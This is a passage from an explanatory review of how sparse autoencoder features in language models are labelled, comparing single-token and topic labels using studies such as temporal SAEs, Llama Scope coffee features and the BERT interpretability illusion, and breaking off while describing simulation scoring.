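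Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B and compared them with Matryoshka SAEs, which divide their features into the same two groups but have no term for neighbouring tokens. To measure flicker, they took each active feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens and divided it by the change in the model's activations. On Gemma, the average was 0.10 for the Temporal SAE's high-level features and 0.15 for the Matryoshka SAE's. The Temporal SAE's low-level features flickered more than the Matryoshka SAE's, at 0.15 compared with 0.12, as one would expect if information about individual tokens had moved there. Both SAEs accounted for 75% of the variation in the model's activations.

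In one demonstration, the researchers joined a Latin passage by Newton, a genetics question and an English translation of the Bhagavad Gita. The most active Matryoshka features included ones labelled as the word "the" and as sentence endings, which switched on and off throughout all three passages. The Temporal SAE had a feature for worship and spiritual practices that responded to the Gita.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers on small numbers of features. Classifiers using temporal SAE features were considerably better than those using ordinary SAE features at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech. Both kinds of SAE used activations from the same language model, so the semantic information was already there, and ordinary training had made less use of it. This is evidence against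 the idea that the model represents only shallow patterns.

However, Bhalla and colleagues found a trade-off between meaning and grammar. When they paired each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour, accuracy rose by 0.11 for identifying the source question but fell by 0.10 for parts of speech.

The new features were no easier to label accurately. In an automated test of whether a label could identify the texts that activate a feature, all the SAEs scored 0.83 on Gemma. A label such as "the word 'the'" can be perfectly accurate, so a dictionary doesn't score higher on this kind of test just for having more features about meaning. The paper doesn't report how many single-token features remain, and the 80% of features in the low-level group can still respond to single tokens.

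The difference is clearer when researchers raise a feature's activation by hand. In their preprint, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) give the example of a feature for medical case reports. At a very high setting, the model still wrote about a patient's chest scan with the Temporal SAE, but kept repeating the digits "52" with the Matryoshka SAE.

### One set of features for a whole passage

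*Beyond Token Scale* stops encoding tokens separately. It takes two neighbouring chunks of text from the same document, each between 32 and 512 tokens long, and runs them through the model independently. (The 128-token stretches mentioned earlier are the ones it uses for scoring labels.) It then averages the model's activations over each chunk, giving μ_A and μ_B. Writing x̂(μ) for what the SAE produces from an average μ, the two main versions minimise these errors:

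- Mean-Chunk: ‖x̂(μ_A) − μ_A‖²
- Cross-Chunk: ½ ( ‖x̂(μ_A) − μ_B‖² + ‖x̂(μ_B) − μ_A‖² )

Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average of the chunk it was given. In a chunk of 128 tokens, one occurrence of "charge" contributes only 1/128 of that average, so a feature for the word does less to reduce the error. Words repeated throughout the chunk can still have a large effect. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the model has processed separately. The subject shared by the two chunks helps with this prediction more than the exact wording does. A third version, Joint-Chunk, combines the two aims.

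The researchers trained all of these on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, along with two token-level SAEs for comparison. They drew 1,000 random features from each dictionary and had a language model examine ten texts that strongly activated each one. A feature passed if at least six of the texts shared a meaning or function and no rule about wording or formatting could explain the pattern. Of the Mean-Chunk features, 34.8% passed, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK, an ordinary token-level SAE.

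This suggests that a purely semantic label would be wrong or incomplete for most features of an ordinary dictionary, even in a model much larger than GPT-2 Small. The other 82.8% of BatchTopK features don't necessarily respond to a single token, since a feature could also fail because it responds to punctuation, a fixed phrase or several unrelated things.

In another test, the researchers selected one feature for backtracking from each dictionary, then rewrote passages to remove the words that usually signal backtracking while keeping the reasoning. For example, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without the word "wait". The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the rewritten passages, compared with under 5% for either token-level SAE. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE detected the most across the five types of reasoning tested.

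Cross-Chunk was best at finding a passage's neighbour from the same document when the two shared few words. It ranked the correct passage in the top five of 749 in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. Mean-Chunk had twice as many semantic features as BatchTopK but was no better at grouping scientific papers by subject. With both of these SAEs, about 67% of a paper's nearest neighbours shared its subject, compared with 71% for Cross-Chunk.

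## What does a label naming the strongest token hide?

When a feature depends on more than the presence of one token, a prime-token label can leave out the words that must come before the token, the subject of the passage, or other tokens that activate the feature just as well. A hundred other features can also have the same label. Researchers have documented all these problems, often by changing the text around a token and checking whether the feature still fired.

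### The words that have to come first

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, ran this kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B. They used Llama Scope, a public set of dictionaries with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers, with labels written by the explainer o4-mini. They typed in single words and short phrases and recorded which tokens activated each feature. Three of the features, listed here by layer and number, have labels that mention coffee but depend on context in very different ways:

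| Feature | Published label | Fires on | Does not fire on | Label that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18/7546 | "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | "coffee" or "poison" after "cup of" or "drank" | "coffee" alone | What someone drinks, after words such as "cup of" or "drank" |
| 17/17320 | "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" | "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" | "Africa" in "zebras from Africa" | The published one |
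| 18/9463 | "mentions of coffee and related terms" | "coffee" in a sentence, alone or after nonsense | "portafilter" and "crema" in a passage about a café | Common words for coffee, in any context |

The published label for 18/7546 names a class of tokens, so it isn't strictly a prime-token label. But it has the same flaw, because it describes the words the feature fires on and omits the words that have to come before them. A reader of the label would wrongly expect the feature to fire on "coffee" by itself, and would not expect it to fire on "poison".

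The explainer probably couldn't have avoided this. In ordinary writing, the word after "cup of" is nearly always a drink, so real examples can't show whether the drink or the phrase matters. Separating the two requires an unlikely phrase such as "cup of poison".

Even that phrase doesn't show whether the feature responds to wording or meaning. It might fire on whatever comes after "cup of", or on anything that someone drinks, including poison. None of the 18 words and phrases in the paper's list for this feature distinguishes the two. "Cup of flour" would, because it has the same wording but flour isn't a drink.

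Another experiment in the paper gives some support to the second reading. Ronge and colleagues artificially raised the feature's activation and had the model continue "My favorite drink is". With the activation unchanged, the model wrote about margaritas. With a moderate increase it wrote "a glass of cold water", and with a larger one "a glass of wine". Raising 18/9463 in the same way produced coffee. The experiment used only one prompt and one random seed, but the results fit a feature for something being drunk better than a feature for coffee.

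The omission can also mislead someone who tries to check the label. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each of five coffee-related features in layer 18. The terms for 18/7546 included "Pinot Noir", "Sauvignon Blanc" and "Cold brew", with no sentence around them. After rescaling, the feature scored only 0.48 on its own ten terms, while three of the other four features scored between 1.89 and 3.38 on the same terms. The low score is more likely because the terms lacked the "cup of" or "drank" that the feature needs, but someone who saw only the scores could conclude that the feature has little to do with drinks. Some of the GPT-2 features that no lone token activates may also need context.

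### The subject of the passage

Feature 17/17320 also depends on context, but the context doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. It fires weakly on "coffee" or "caffeine" alone and most strongly on words near a reference to coffee. Its prime token could therefore be a word like "Africa". A reader who saw only that word as the label would expect the feature to fire on texts about African wildlife, deserts or elections, where it would presumably stay at zero.

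Here o4-mini's semantic-pattern label is better, since "origins" covers "coffee from Africa" well. The published list appears to mark the second half of "Ethiopia" as active when the word stands alone, which doesn't quite fit the paper's summary that the feature fires only near coffee-related terms. Ethiopia is famous for its coffee, so the name may be enough to suggest coffee.

Ronge and colleagues tried only a few words of context for each feature, and they describe their examples as a warning against hasty generalisation, not as a representative sample. Their results show that context-dependence "is not in any way apparent" from labels like these, but they don't show how often it makes a label wrong.

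### Other tokens that work as well

The third feature, 18/9463, barely depends on context. It fires on "coffee" even at the end of the nonsense string "iwern owk ail coffee". A prime-token label would describe this correctly but omit the other words that activate the feature. In a passage about a barista, the feature also fired on "espresso", and it fired on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations of the passage.

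To check how specific the feature was, the researchers wrote sentences at four levels of relevance, from quantum physics at the bottom to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse at the top. Both the highest and the average activation rose from each level to the next. The published label is therefore roughly right, with exceptions in both directions. The feature missed "ristretto", and it appears to fire on part of the capitalised word "Coffin". (For some other features in the paper, which follow "coff" or "exposure" almost regardless of meaning, the semantic label is the one that fails.)

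A label naming the strongest token can also mislead because a token is often only part of a word. In Ronge and colleagues' study, every coffee feature that responded to "cappuccino" did so only on its middle piece, "app". If that were a feature's strongest activation, its prime-token label would be "app", and most readers would think of software.

Bricken and colleagues found a feature in their one-layer model whose strongest token is equally unhelpful as a label. The feature fires on "pone" in strings such as "@pone.0082392", where "pone" stands for the journal PLOS ONE, and occasionally on "pgen" and "pcbi", which stand for two of its sister journals. The label "pone" would correctly identify most of the firings but not what they have in common. The label "abbreviated names of PLOS journals in citations" would also cover the other two tokens, and it would exclude "pone" when the word means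 cornbread.

### A hundred features with the same label

About a hundred of the token-in-context features that Bricken and colleagues describe respond mainly to "the". Prime-token labels for these features would be true but incomplete, and because they would all be the same, someone searching the dictionary couldn't tell the features apart.

Most of these features come from what Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. They trained dictionaries of increasing size on the same model, and a feature in a small dictionary often corresponded to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. To match features, they calculated the cosine similarity between two features' activations twice, first on only the tokens where one fires and then on only the tokens where the other fires. They linked the pair if the larger value was above about 0.4. The links didn't form a simple tree, because some features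 merged as others split.

In the smallest dictionary, with 512 features, one feature covers "the" in mathematical prose generally. The dictionary with 16,384 features has more specialised versions, which differ in the words they make more likely after "the":

| Prime-token label | Label with context | Words made more likely |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | "the" in mathematical prose | "denominator", "remainder", "theorem" |
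| "the" | "the" in machine learning | "dataset", "classifier" |
| "the" | "the" in abstract algebra and topology | "quotient", "subgroup" |
| "the" | "the" in gravitation and field theory | "gauge", "Lagrangian", "spacetime" |

The right-hand column is useful evidence for the labels in the middle. The SAE's training doesn't use the model's next-token predictions, so it doesn't directly favor features whose predictions match their contexts.

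Splitting also affects features that seem to depend on a single token. Small dictionaries contained features that seemed to fire on every instance of one token, such as the " P" at the start of "Pattern" when the tokenizer breaks that word into two tokens. Bricken and colleagues thought at first that these features might be a bug, because a language model can learn which tokens usually follow " P" without using the neurons they were studying, and so would not need those neurons' capacity for the task.

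Their explanation is that the model has many features for " P" in different contexts, and a small dictionary can't separate them. In larger dictionaries they found several " P" features, which respond in different contexts and affect the next token differently. If they are right, a prime-token label can be accurate for the feature in the small dictionary and still hide what the language model does with the token.

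This doesn't contradict the finding of Cho and colleagues that wider dictionaries contain more single-token features, because their purity measure ignores context.

A correct prime-token label also doesn't show whether the feature reflects anything the model learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers inside each of a model's weight matrices, which destroyed whatever the model had learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. The dictionary still contained many single-token features, including ones for "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop, though most of the other features made little sense to them. A dictionary can therefore acquire single-token features just because the tokens are in the text.

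### What a string encodes

Sometimes the shared pattern is hard to see even with the full text available. Base64 writes any computer data with 64 characters: letters, digits, "+" and "/". Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. In their dictionary with 4,096 features, three features covered these tokens between them.

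Two of the features are fairly simple. One fires mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. This distinction is useful to the model because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a lone "8" can't begin with a digit. The digit feature therefore raises the probability of another digit much less than the letter feature does.

The third feature had no obvious rule. The clue was "ICAgICAg", a token to which it responded particularly strongly. In base64 the characters I, C, A and g stand for the numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32. Written with six binary digits each, these are

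001000 000010 000000 100000

Regrouped into eights, the same digits are

00100000 00100000 00100000

Each group is now the number 32, which represents a space in ASCII, the standard code for English letters, digits and punctuation. "ICAg" therefore encodes three spaces, and the whole token encodes six, which might begin a line of indented text.

Bricken and colleagues then decoded the strongest examples for all three features. Decoding only works on groups of four characters that start in the right place, so they looked for the stretch of each string that decoded to the most readable characters. Only the third feature's examples contained stretches of readable text.

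A prime-token label of "ICAgICAg" would mean nothing to most readers, and the semantic-pattern label "base64 strings" would fit all three features. "Base64 that encodes plain text" is better than either. But the comparison used only the strongest examples, so it doesn't show whether this label also fits where the feature fires weakly.

Here, the strongest token was a clue that led the researchers to the pattern. An explainer that couldn't decode the string and had to answer in a few words would have had little chance of finding that pattern.

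### Evidence spread over the whole text

For some units, no single token or phrase matters much. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* looks for such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. It calculates from the model's weights how the earlier text affects each neuron, rather than collecting the texts on which each neuron peaks. The current token is always " the", placed halfway through the 1,024 tokens the model can read at once.

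Information from earlier tokens reaches the neuron through attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one position to another. Six heads in the first layer spread their attention over a long stretch of text and depend only weakly on which words are in it. Their combined effect on neuron j is therefore close to a weighted sum over the text:

Σ pᵢ cⱼ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and cⱼ(xᵢ) is how much that token pushes the neuron up or down. The weight pᵢ depends on the position, and the weights add up to about 1. If 500 earlier tokens had equal weight, each would contribute 1/500 of its value, so the neuron responds to the accumulated evidence of many words.

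The method also needs one ordinary text to set the scale of the six heads, but it can find neurons that aren't active on that text. It keeps a neuron if at least 20 tokens have values above 5 or below -5, which leaves over a hundred neurons. Many correspond to a recognisable subject, such as astronomy, religion or computer code.

Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. "British", "favour", "centre" and "programme" raise its activation, while "favor", "center", "mom" and "Texas" lower it. Because the current token is " the" in every case, the difference can only come from the surrounding text. The neuron's prime token could be almost any word that occurred in a very British article, so a reader would learn almost nothing from a label that names it.

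Even a list of the most influential tokens can be misleading. The first three for neuron 704 are "pract", "foc" and "recogn", which look like noise. They are probably there because GPT-2 has a single token for "recognize" but splits "recognise" into pieces.

The label also depends on which end of the token list one reads. In the paper, DeepSeek R1 named the neurons from their token lists, with instructions to leave out the tokens at the bottom if they were generic. For neuron 704 and a similar neuron, it left them out and chose "UK Culture and Governance". "BBC" and "NHS" fit that label, but "Sydney" and "Melbourne" do not. The contrast between "favour" and "favor" is visible only when one reads both ends of the list, and it supports the paper's own description of the neuron as a detector of Commonwealth English.

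That description may still be incomplete. The tokens that push the neuron's activation down include "GOP", "baseball" and "Iowa", so it may respond to American subjects as well as American spelling. Testing it on an article about Iowa with British spelling would help separate the two.

The weighted sum closely tracked the true combined effect of the six heads on 1,000 random web texts, with a median correlation of 0.95. It did worse on texts with an unusual share of common function words, and consistently underestimated the effect of the Bible on a neuron for religious text. These checks test the size of the effect, so they can't determine which label is right.

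### Why the maximum can't show these things

Read as a prediction, a prime-token label makes two claims:

- the feature fires on that token in every context
- the feature fires on no other token

A feature's highest activation is a single value from one place in one text, so it does not show that the feature fires on that token wherever it appears, or that it fires only on that token. Feature 18/7546, for example, does not fire on "coffee" by itself but does fire on "poison" in the right place, so the label "coffee" would be wrong on both counts.

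One can object that strong activations matter more. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, a feature's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation, so a label that is wrong about the strongest activations does more harm than one that is wrong about the weakest. They therefore argue that strong activations are the most important to interpret correctly, although they have no conclusive argument that the same holds in larger models.

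How well a label based on the strongest examples describes a feature depends on how the feature's activations are distributed. For the Arabic feature, such a label describes most of what the feature does, because most of its total activation comes from Arabic text. When the feature is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script, but above an activation of 5 the share is 98%.

A label naming only the strongest token describes the invented "charge" feature poorly. If its 1,000 firings on "charge" have an average activation of 9 and its 5,000 firings on "indict" and "accuse" have an average of 5, the total activation is 9,000 on "charge" and 25,000 on the other two words. "Charge" then accounts for only 26% of the total, even when each firing is weighted by its strength.

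Bricken and colleagues had seen many polysemantic neurons that seemed to have one meaning in their top examples but had several at lower activations. For their main test of interpretability, they therefore divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. One author rated 412 of these intervals, from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. A rating above 8 meant, roughly, that the unit was quite interpretable, and a rating of 0 meant that he couldn't form any hypothesis about what it represented. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Even for features, the upper intervals fitted the proposed interpretation better than the lower ones.

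## When is the broader, semantic label the wrong one?

A semantic-pattern label is wrong when the feature responds to one token or a few letters, but the label names a topic that usually appears with them. It is also wrong when it names a topic much broader than what the feature responds to. Both kinds of wrong label can fit every example given to the explainer, so a reader has little reason to doubt them.

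### Letters that look like topics

Ronge and colleagues, whose tests on Llama 3.1 8B showed how much context a label can leave out, also found three features with labels that are too semantic:

| Feature | Published label | Also fires on | What it seems to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29/30028 | "references to coffee" | "coffin" | The letters "coff" |
| 18/6893 | "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | "morsel", "morals" | The letters "mor" |
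| 18/14711 | "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | "exposure" in photography | The word "exposure" |

The researchers found the extra firings by writing short passages that used the same letters or word in unrelated senses. They then steered each feature. A steering coefficient of 0 leaves the model unchanged, a positive one strengthens the feature, and a negative one suppresses it.

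The test of feature 29/30028 used a sentence about a funeral that broke off after "five people lowered the". The unsteered model continued with "coffin into the grave". With the feature steered at a coefficient of -20, the model wrote "casket into the ground". If the feature were about coffee, suppressing it should not have affected a sentence about a funeral. The model kept the meaning but avoided the word "coffin", as expected if the feature tracks "coff".

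Strengthening the same feature is less informative. Given "My favorite drink is", the model still wrote about margaritas at a coefficient of 5 but switched to coffee at 10. This doesn't favor the published label, because strengthening "coff" would have the same effect, since coffee is the obvious drink that starts with those letters.

The label may not fit even ordinary mentions of coffee. In a passage about a café, the feature did not fire on or around the coffee terms. The paper attributes this to "coffee" being its own token, but elsewhere describes the feature as firing on "coffee" too, so it's unclear how much of the published label is accurate.

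A steering test can easily confirm a wrong label, as happened with the Morocco feature. With a coefficient of 10, the model changed its example of a North African country from Algeria to Morocco. But when Ronge and colleagues gave it the prompt "My day starts" and a coefficient of 15, it wrote about waking up "in the morning" and a "morning routine", and never mentioned Morocco. Someone who had tried only the first prompt would have accepted the label. A prompt about the label's topic can't distinguish a feature that promotes the topic from one that promotes the letters, because either could make the model write "Morocco".

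With the exposure feature suppressed, the model wrote that photographers can change the "way a picture looks" instead of the "exposure", but it still explained shutter speed and aperture. On a prompt about chemical experiments, suppressing the feature replaced advice to wear protective glasses with advice on pouring chemicals properly. Neither of the chemistry continuations contains the word "exposure", so the feature may have something to do with hazards after all. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from one pair of continuations, and the steered text still warns that some chemicals react with each other.

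Ronge and colleagues leave the cause of these failures open. The feature may combine several human concepts, the explainer may have described it badly, or the steering may have failed. They also argue that features for "coff" and "mor" undermine the claim that SAEs extract human concepts. That is a fair criticism of the dictionary, but such features can still be labeled clearly, for example as "words containing 'coff'".

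Other semantic labels in the paper held up well. Feature 17/16706, "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness", fired on "regret", "grief" and "sorrow", which share no obvious string. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with "the day I lost my sight". The researchers chose the examples of both kinds, so their results show that semantic labels can fail this way, but not how often.

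### Different features, similar labels

A topic label can also be too vague to tell one feature from another. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels across the model's 32 layers, including five in layer 18. In the test described earlier, they scored all five on the ten terms chosen to suit each label. If the labels distinguished the features, each feature should have scored highest on its own terms. Only two did:

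| Label that the terms were chosen to suit | Score of the feature with that label | Highest-scoring feature |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | Coffee-related experiences, 3.38 |
| Coffee and related terms | 2.02 | The same feature |
| Coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | Cafés and coffee culture, 1.81 |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | The same feature |
| Coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | Coffee and related terms, 4.16 |

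The choice of terms explains some of this. The terms for cultural significance include "Coffee as ritual" and "Coffee as community". The feature for coffee and related terms fires on "coffee" almost anywhere, so it scores high on them, as its label would lead us to expect. The drinks feature, as explained earlier, needs words such as "cup of", which its terms lacked. The test does show that someone choosing a feature by its label would often choose badly, but the five features could still be quite different.

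The steering results suggest that the five features do differ. With a coefficient of 2 and the prompt about a favorite drink, three of them made the model write about coffee, while the model still wrote about margaritas with the other two. At a coefficient of 30 the text became incoherent, but the fragments still differed. The café feature produced fragments about sitting and reading over a coffee. The cultural significance feature made the model repeat "tea", "estate", "orthodox" and "pek", which look like vocabulary from the tea trade. That feature may have as much to do with tea as with coffee, which its label doesn't indicate.

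Three features in different layers have exactly the same label, "references to coffee". One is 29/30028, the "coff" feature, and the others are 6/25623 and 19/12587. In the passage about a café, the features in layers 6 and 19 fired on and around coffee terms, unlike the one in layer 29. Steering separated all three. At a coefficient of 5:

- the layer 6 feature produced little except the word "coffee", over and over
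- the layer 19 feature produced a fluent paragraph about drinking coffee black
- the layer 29 feature left the model writing about margaritas

Layer depth could explain much of the difference in steering. Ronge and colleagues observed that steering tends to have chaotic effects in early layers and little effect in late ones, whatever the feature. The different firing patterns are harder to attribute to depth.

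Other features share a label too. In the paper's list, features in layers 18, 27 and 29 all have the label "references to coffee and its cultural significance". A label can also be much broader than its feature. A layer 27 feature labelled "words related to coffee" fired on only two of the coffee-related terms the researchers tried, "frappuccino" and "arabica".

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in 2,000 features from layer 15 of the same language model by measuring how often features that point in clearly different directions had very similar labels. The rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 6.7% for labels written by Claude, a stronger explainer. It was 3.7% for an explainer they had trained to write labels that make features fire. For example, two of the default labels begin "technical terms related to", and one continues with web development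 and design, the other with databases and software development. The trained explainer described the first feature as HTML and CSS elements and the second as code for filling and migrating databases.

The same description should rarely fit features this far apart, so the higher rate is a reason to distrust broad labels. A low rate doesn't prove that the labels are right, though, because two false labels can also differ.

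### Why explainers choose a topic

A token and its usual subject tend to appear together. Most texts containing "Morocco" are about Morocco, so an explainer given only those texts can't determine whether the feature responds to the country as a topic or to the word itself.

Suppose a feature fires equally strongly on "coff" in any word, and 95% of those words relate to coffee. If the explainer gets five examples, the chance that all of them relate to coffee is 0.95⁵, or 77%. With 20 examples, it is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If 99% of the words relate to coffee, the chance with 20 examples rises to 82%. Collecting more examples of the same kind therefore helps only slowly when words unrelated to coffee are rare.

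The explainer's label can sometimes reflect a shared spelling without mentioning it. In layer 1, a feature has the label "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". The explainer was presumably shown both words. Only their spelling connects them, but the label describes them as two topics.

The wording of the task makes generalising more likely, as in the sample answer that gave medical conditions as the label for a neuron active only on "arrest". Liu and Deng (2026) write in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that the resulting labels are often broad summaries of text that occurs together. They also cite earlier work in which giving the explainer more context made its labels vaguer. Extra context adds information about the passage's topic, most of which is irrelevant if the feature responds to a single word.

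The label "semantic" can mislead here too. Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if the tokens most closely tied to it have similar spellings and embeddings, and its influence is concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that met these criteria is tied to "Ex", "EX", "exh" and "EXC", which seem to have two letters in common more than a meaning.

Most explainers also get no feedback when a label is wrong. *SAGE* (2025) points out that methods that write a label in one pass often don't test it against the feature. He et al. tested their labels by having a language model write texts to fit each one and measuring whether the feature fired on them.

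One feature in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B had the label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about buttons in an HTML template fitted that label, but the feature's activation was zero. The researchers' own label named the programming language Dart and several parts of its libraries. A sentence written to fit their label produced an activation of 135.5, well above the highest value stored on Neuronpedia, 80.6.

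GPT-5 labeled another feature, in Llama 3.1 8B, as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", but a sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate it. The label from He and colleagues described film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence listing three such titles activated the feature strongly.

These two failures differ slightly from the one with "coff". Dart is used for programming and "hates" is a third-person verb, so the broad labels do include what the features respond to, but they are wrong because they also include many things the features ignore. The replacement labels may still be too specific. All three examples in the "Hates" sentence were film titles, so we can't tell from it whether the feature needs a title or only the word.

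A topic label can also be wrong when it is based on the strongest examples of a feature that fires almost everywhere. Ronge and colleagues found a layer 15 feature labeled as discussions of climate change, although it is active on 96.7% of tokens. Its strongest examples may well be about the climate, but nearly all of its activations must be on other text. Someone using the feature to search for texts on climate change would get nearly every text.

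Some newer instructions are meant to prevent labels like these. *C²R* (2026) tells its human annotators to be neither too specific nor too broad, and one of its sample answers is about the letters "Ent" at the start of words. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters labels with a language model, which is instructed to treat the place where the feature fires most strongly as the main evidence and not to reward a label that describes only the topic of the whole sentence.

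### Features that switch on and off within a text

That last rule addresses a more general problem. A label such as "legal proceedings" describes a whole text, but an SAE feature has a separate activation at every token. The label may be true of every text in which the feature fires without explaining why it fires at the third word and not the fourth. One can therefore object that a semantic label makes a feature seem much better understood than it is.

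Many properties that people find meaningful belong to a stretch of text. If a passage is a court report, for example, that is equally true at each of its tokens. But ordinary SAE training penalises activation at every token, so a court-report feature that stayed active throughout the passage would be penalised repeatedly. It should stay active only where it reduces the reconstruction error by more than the penalty.

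Take the sentence about the prosecutor, and suppose that a court-report feature costs 1 unit wherever it is active. The benefits here are invented:

| Token | The | prosecutor | read | the | charge | aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in error | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Feature | Off | Off | On | Off | Off | On |

The feature would fire on "read" and "aloud", and a person reading the sentence would not see why. A real encoder can't optimize its activation separately at each token, but training pushes it in this direction. The label "court reports" would be a poor description of where the feature fires, even though it fits the texts perfectly.

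*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives some support for this picture. It reports that conceptual features in token-level SAEs commonly activate at scattered positions, so it trains its SAE on the model's activations averaged over a whole span.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature a state that carries over from one token to the next. Each change to the state is multiplied by 1 − λ, so when λ is 0.9, a jump of 10 becomes 1. The slowest features had smooth states, but their activations varied more from token to token than those of the baseline SAEs. So a feature can track something that changes slowly even when its activations look erratic.

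The temporal SAEs of Bhalla and colleagues reduced the flicker in some of their features. *Beyond Token Scale* argues that training still rewards these SAEs for capturing surface details as well as meaning, because they have to reconstruct each token's activations. Both papers attribute part of the problem to ordinary training.

Some puzzling patterns do follow a rule, though. The rule behind the base64 feature described earlier wasn't obvious until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings. An explanation based only on topic may likewise miss a rule about grammar or about what comes next.

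Later layers can use attention to combine information from many positions, so a feature's scattered firings might together serve as evidence about the whole passage, even though no single firing makes sense alone. In that case, "court reports" could be a good description of what the firings indicate together, even if it predicts poorly where they occur. This weakens another argument for studying single tokens, which is that the activations at one position are what the model can use directly.

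### Different texts, different concepts

A label can fit every top example and still depend on which collection of texts the examples came from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) discovered this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before researchers began applying SAEs to language models. BERT, an earlier language model from Google, represents a sentence with 768 numbers in its final layer. The researchers treated each number as a neuron and ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model.

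The paper lists top sentences for neuron 221 from three of the four collections, and in each of the three the neuron seemed to have a clear meaning:

| Collection | The neuron's top sentences |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Ask about the meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | Begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Describe someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

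Someone who saw only one of these three collections could have written a convincing semantic label that the other two would have contradicted.

The effect was common. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets and 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

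The researchers also tried random directions, each an arbitrary mixture of all 768 numbers. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top examples for these directions. The random directions were as easy to label as neurons, even though nobody had reason to think they were meaningful. A shared topic among a direction's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction to represent the topic.

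Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, the collections differ so much that a simple classifier could use BERT's representations to tell which collection a sentence came from. The strongest examples from each collection therefore tend to come from different regions of the representation space.

Second, BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along a direction will therefore probably be near each other and share a subject, even if the direction doesn't represent that subject. The researchers tested this by comparing the similarities among these top sentences with the similarities between them and their nearest neighbours. The two matched more closely for directions with a recognisable pattern, with an average overlap score of 0.026 compared with 0.010 for the others.

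Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 0.56 per direction and another found 1.6. A few unusual sentences also dominated the Quora examples, where the most distant 1% accounted for 48% of all top activations, but the illusion persisted without them.

Some directions had a stable meaning. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for between 23% and 30% of neuron–token pairs, but it did so in all four collections for only 1.9%. Most of these patterns therefore depended on the collection. Still, 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, so the paper doesn't show that neurons are meaningless.

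The researchers advise testing an interpretation on several datasets, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Testing the "coff" feature on a collection of funeral notices would probably have been enough to show that the label was wrong. It is less certain how far the rest of the result applies to SAE features. The experiment used one activation per sentence for each BERT neuron, and its directions were random, whereas SAE training selects directions that are useful for reconstruction. But nothing in that training prevents a feature's top examples from sharing a topic by accident.

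Later papers also use "interpretability illusion" for other problems. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) applies the term to misleading conclusions drawn from simplified versions of a model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) applies it to experiments that replace part of a model's activations to find out what that part does.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that last use. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov et al.'s definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their method. This criticism doesn't affect the BERT result, which comes from reading a neuron's top examples without changing the model's activations.

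## How can the two kinds of label be tested against each other?

"Charge" and "accusing someone of a crime" both predict that the invented feature will fire on the prosecutor's sentence. Their predictions differ for the texts about the phone's charge and the indicted mayor. Texts like those two show which label is better, but the standard automated tests contain very few of them, so a wrong label can score almost as well as a right one.

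### How the standard scores work

The most common tests give the label to another language model, the scorer, which has to predict from it how the feature behaves.

The oldest method is simulation, which Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL. As mentioned earlier, the scorer guesses the activation at every token from the label, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. For the prosecutor's sentence, with one token per word, the guesses might look like this:

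| | The | prosecutor | read | the | charge | aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Guess from "charge" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
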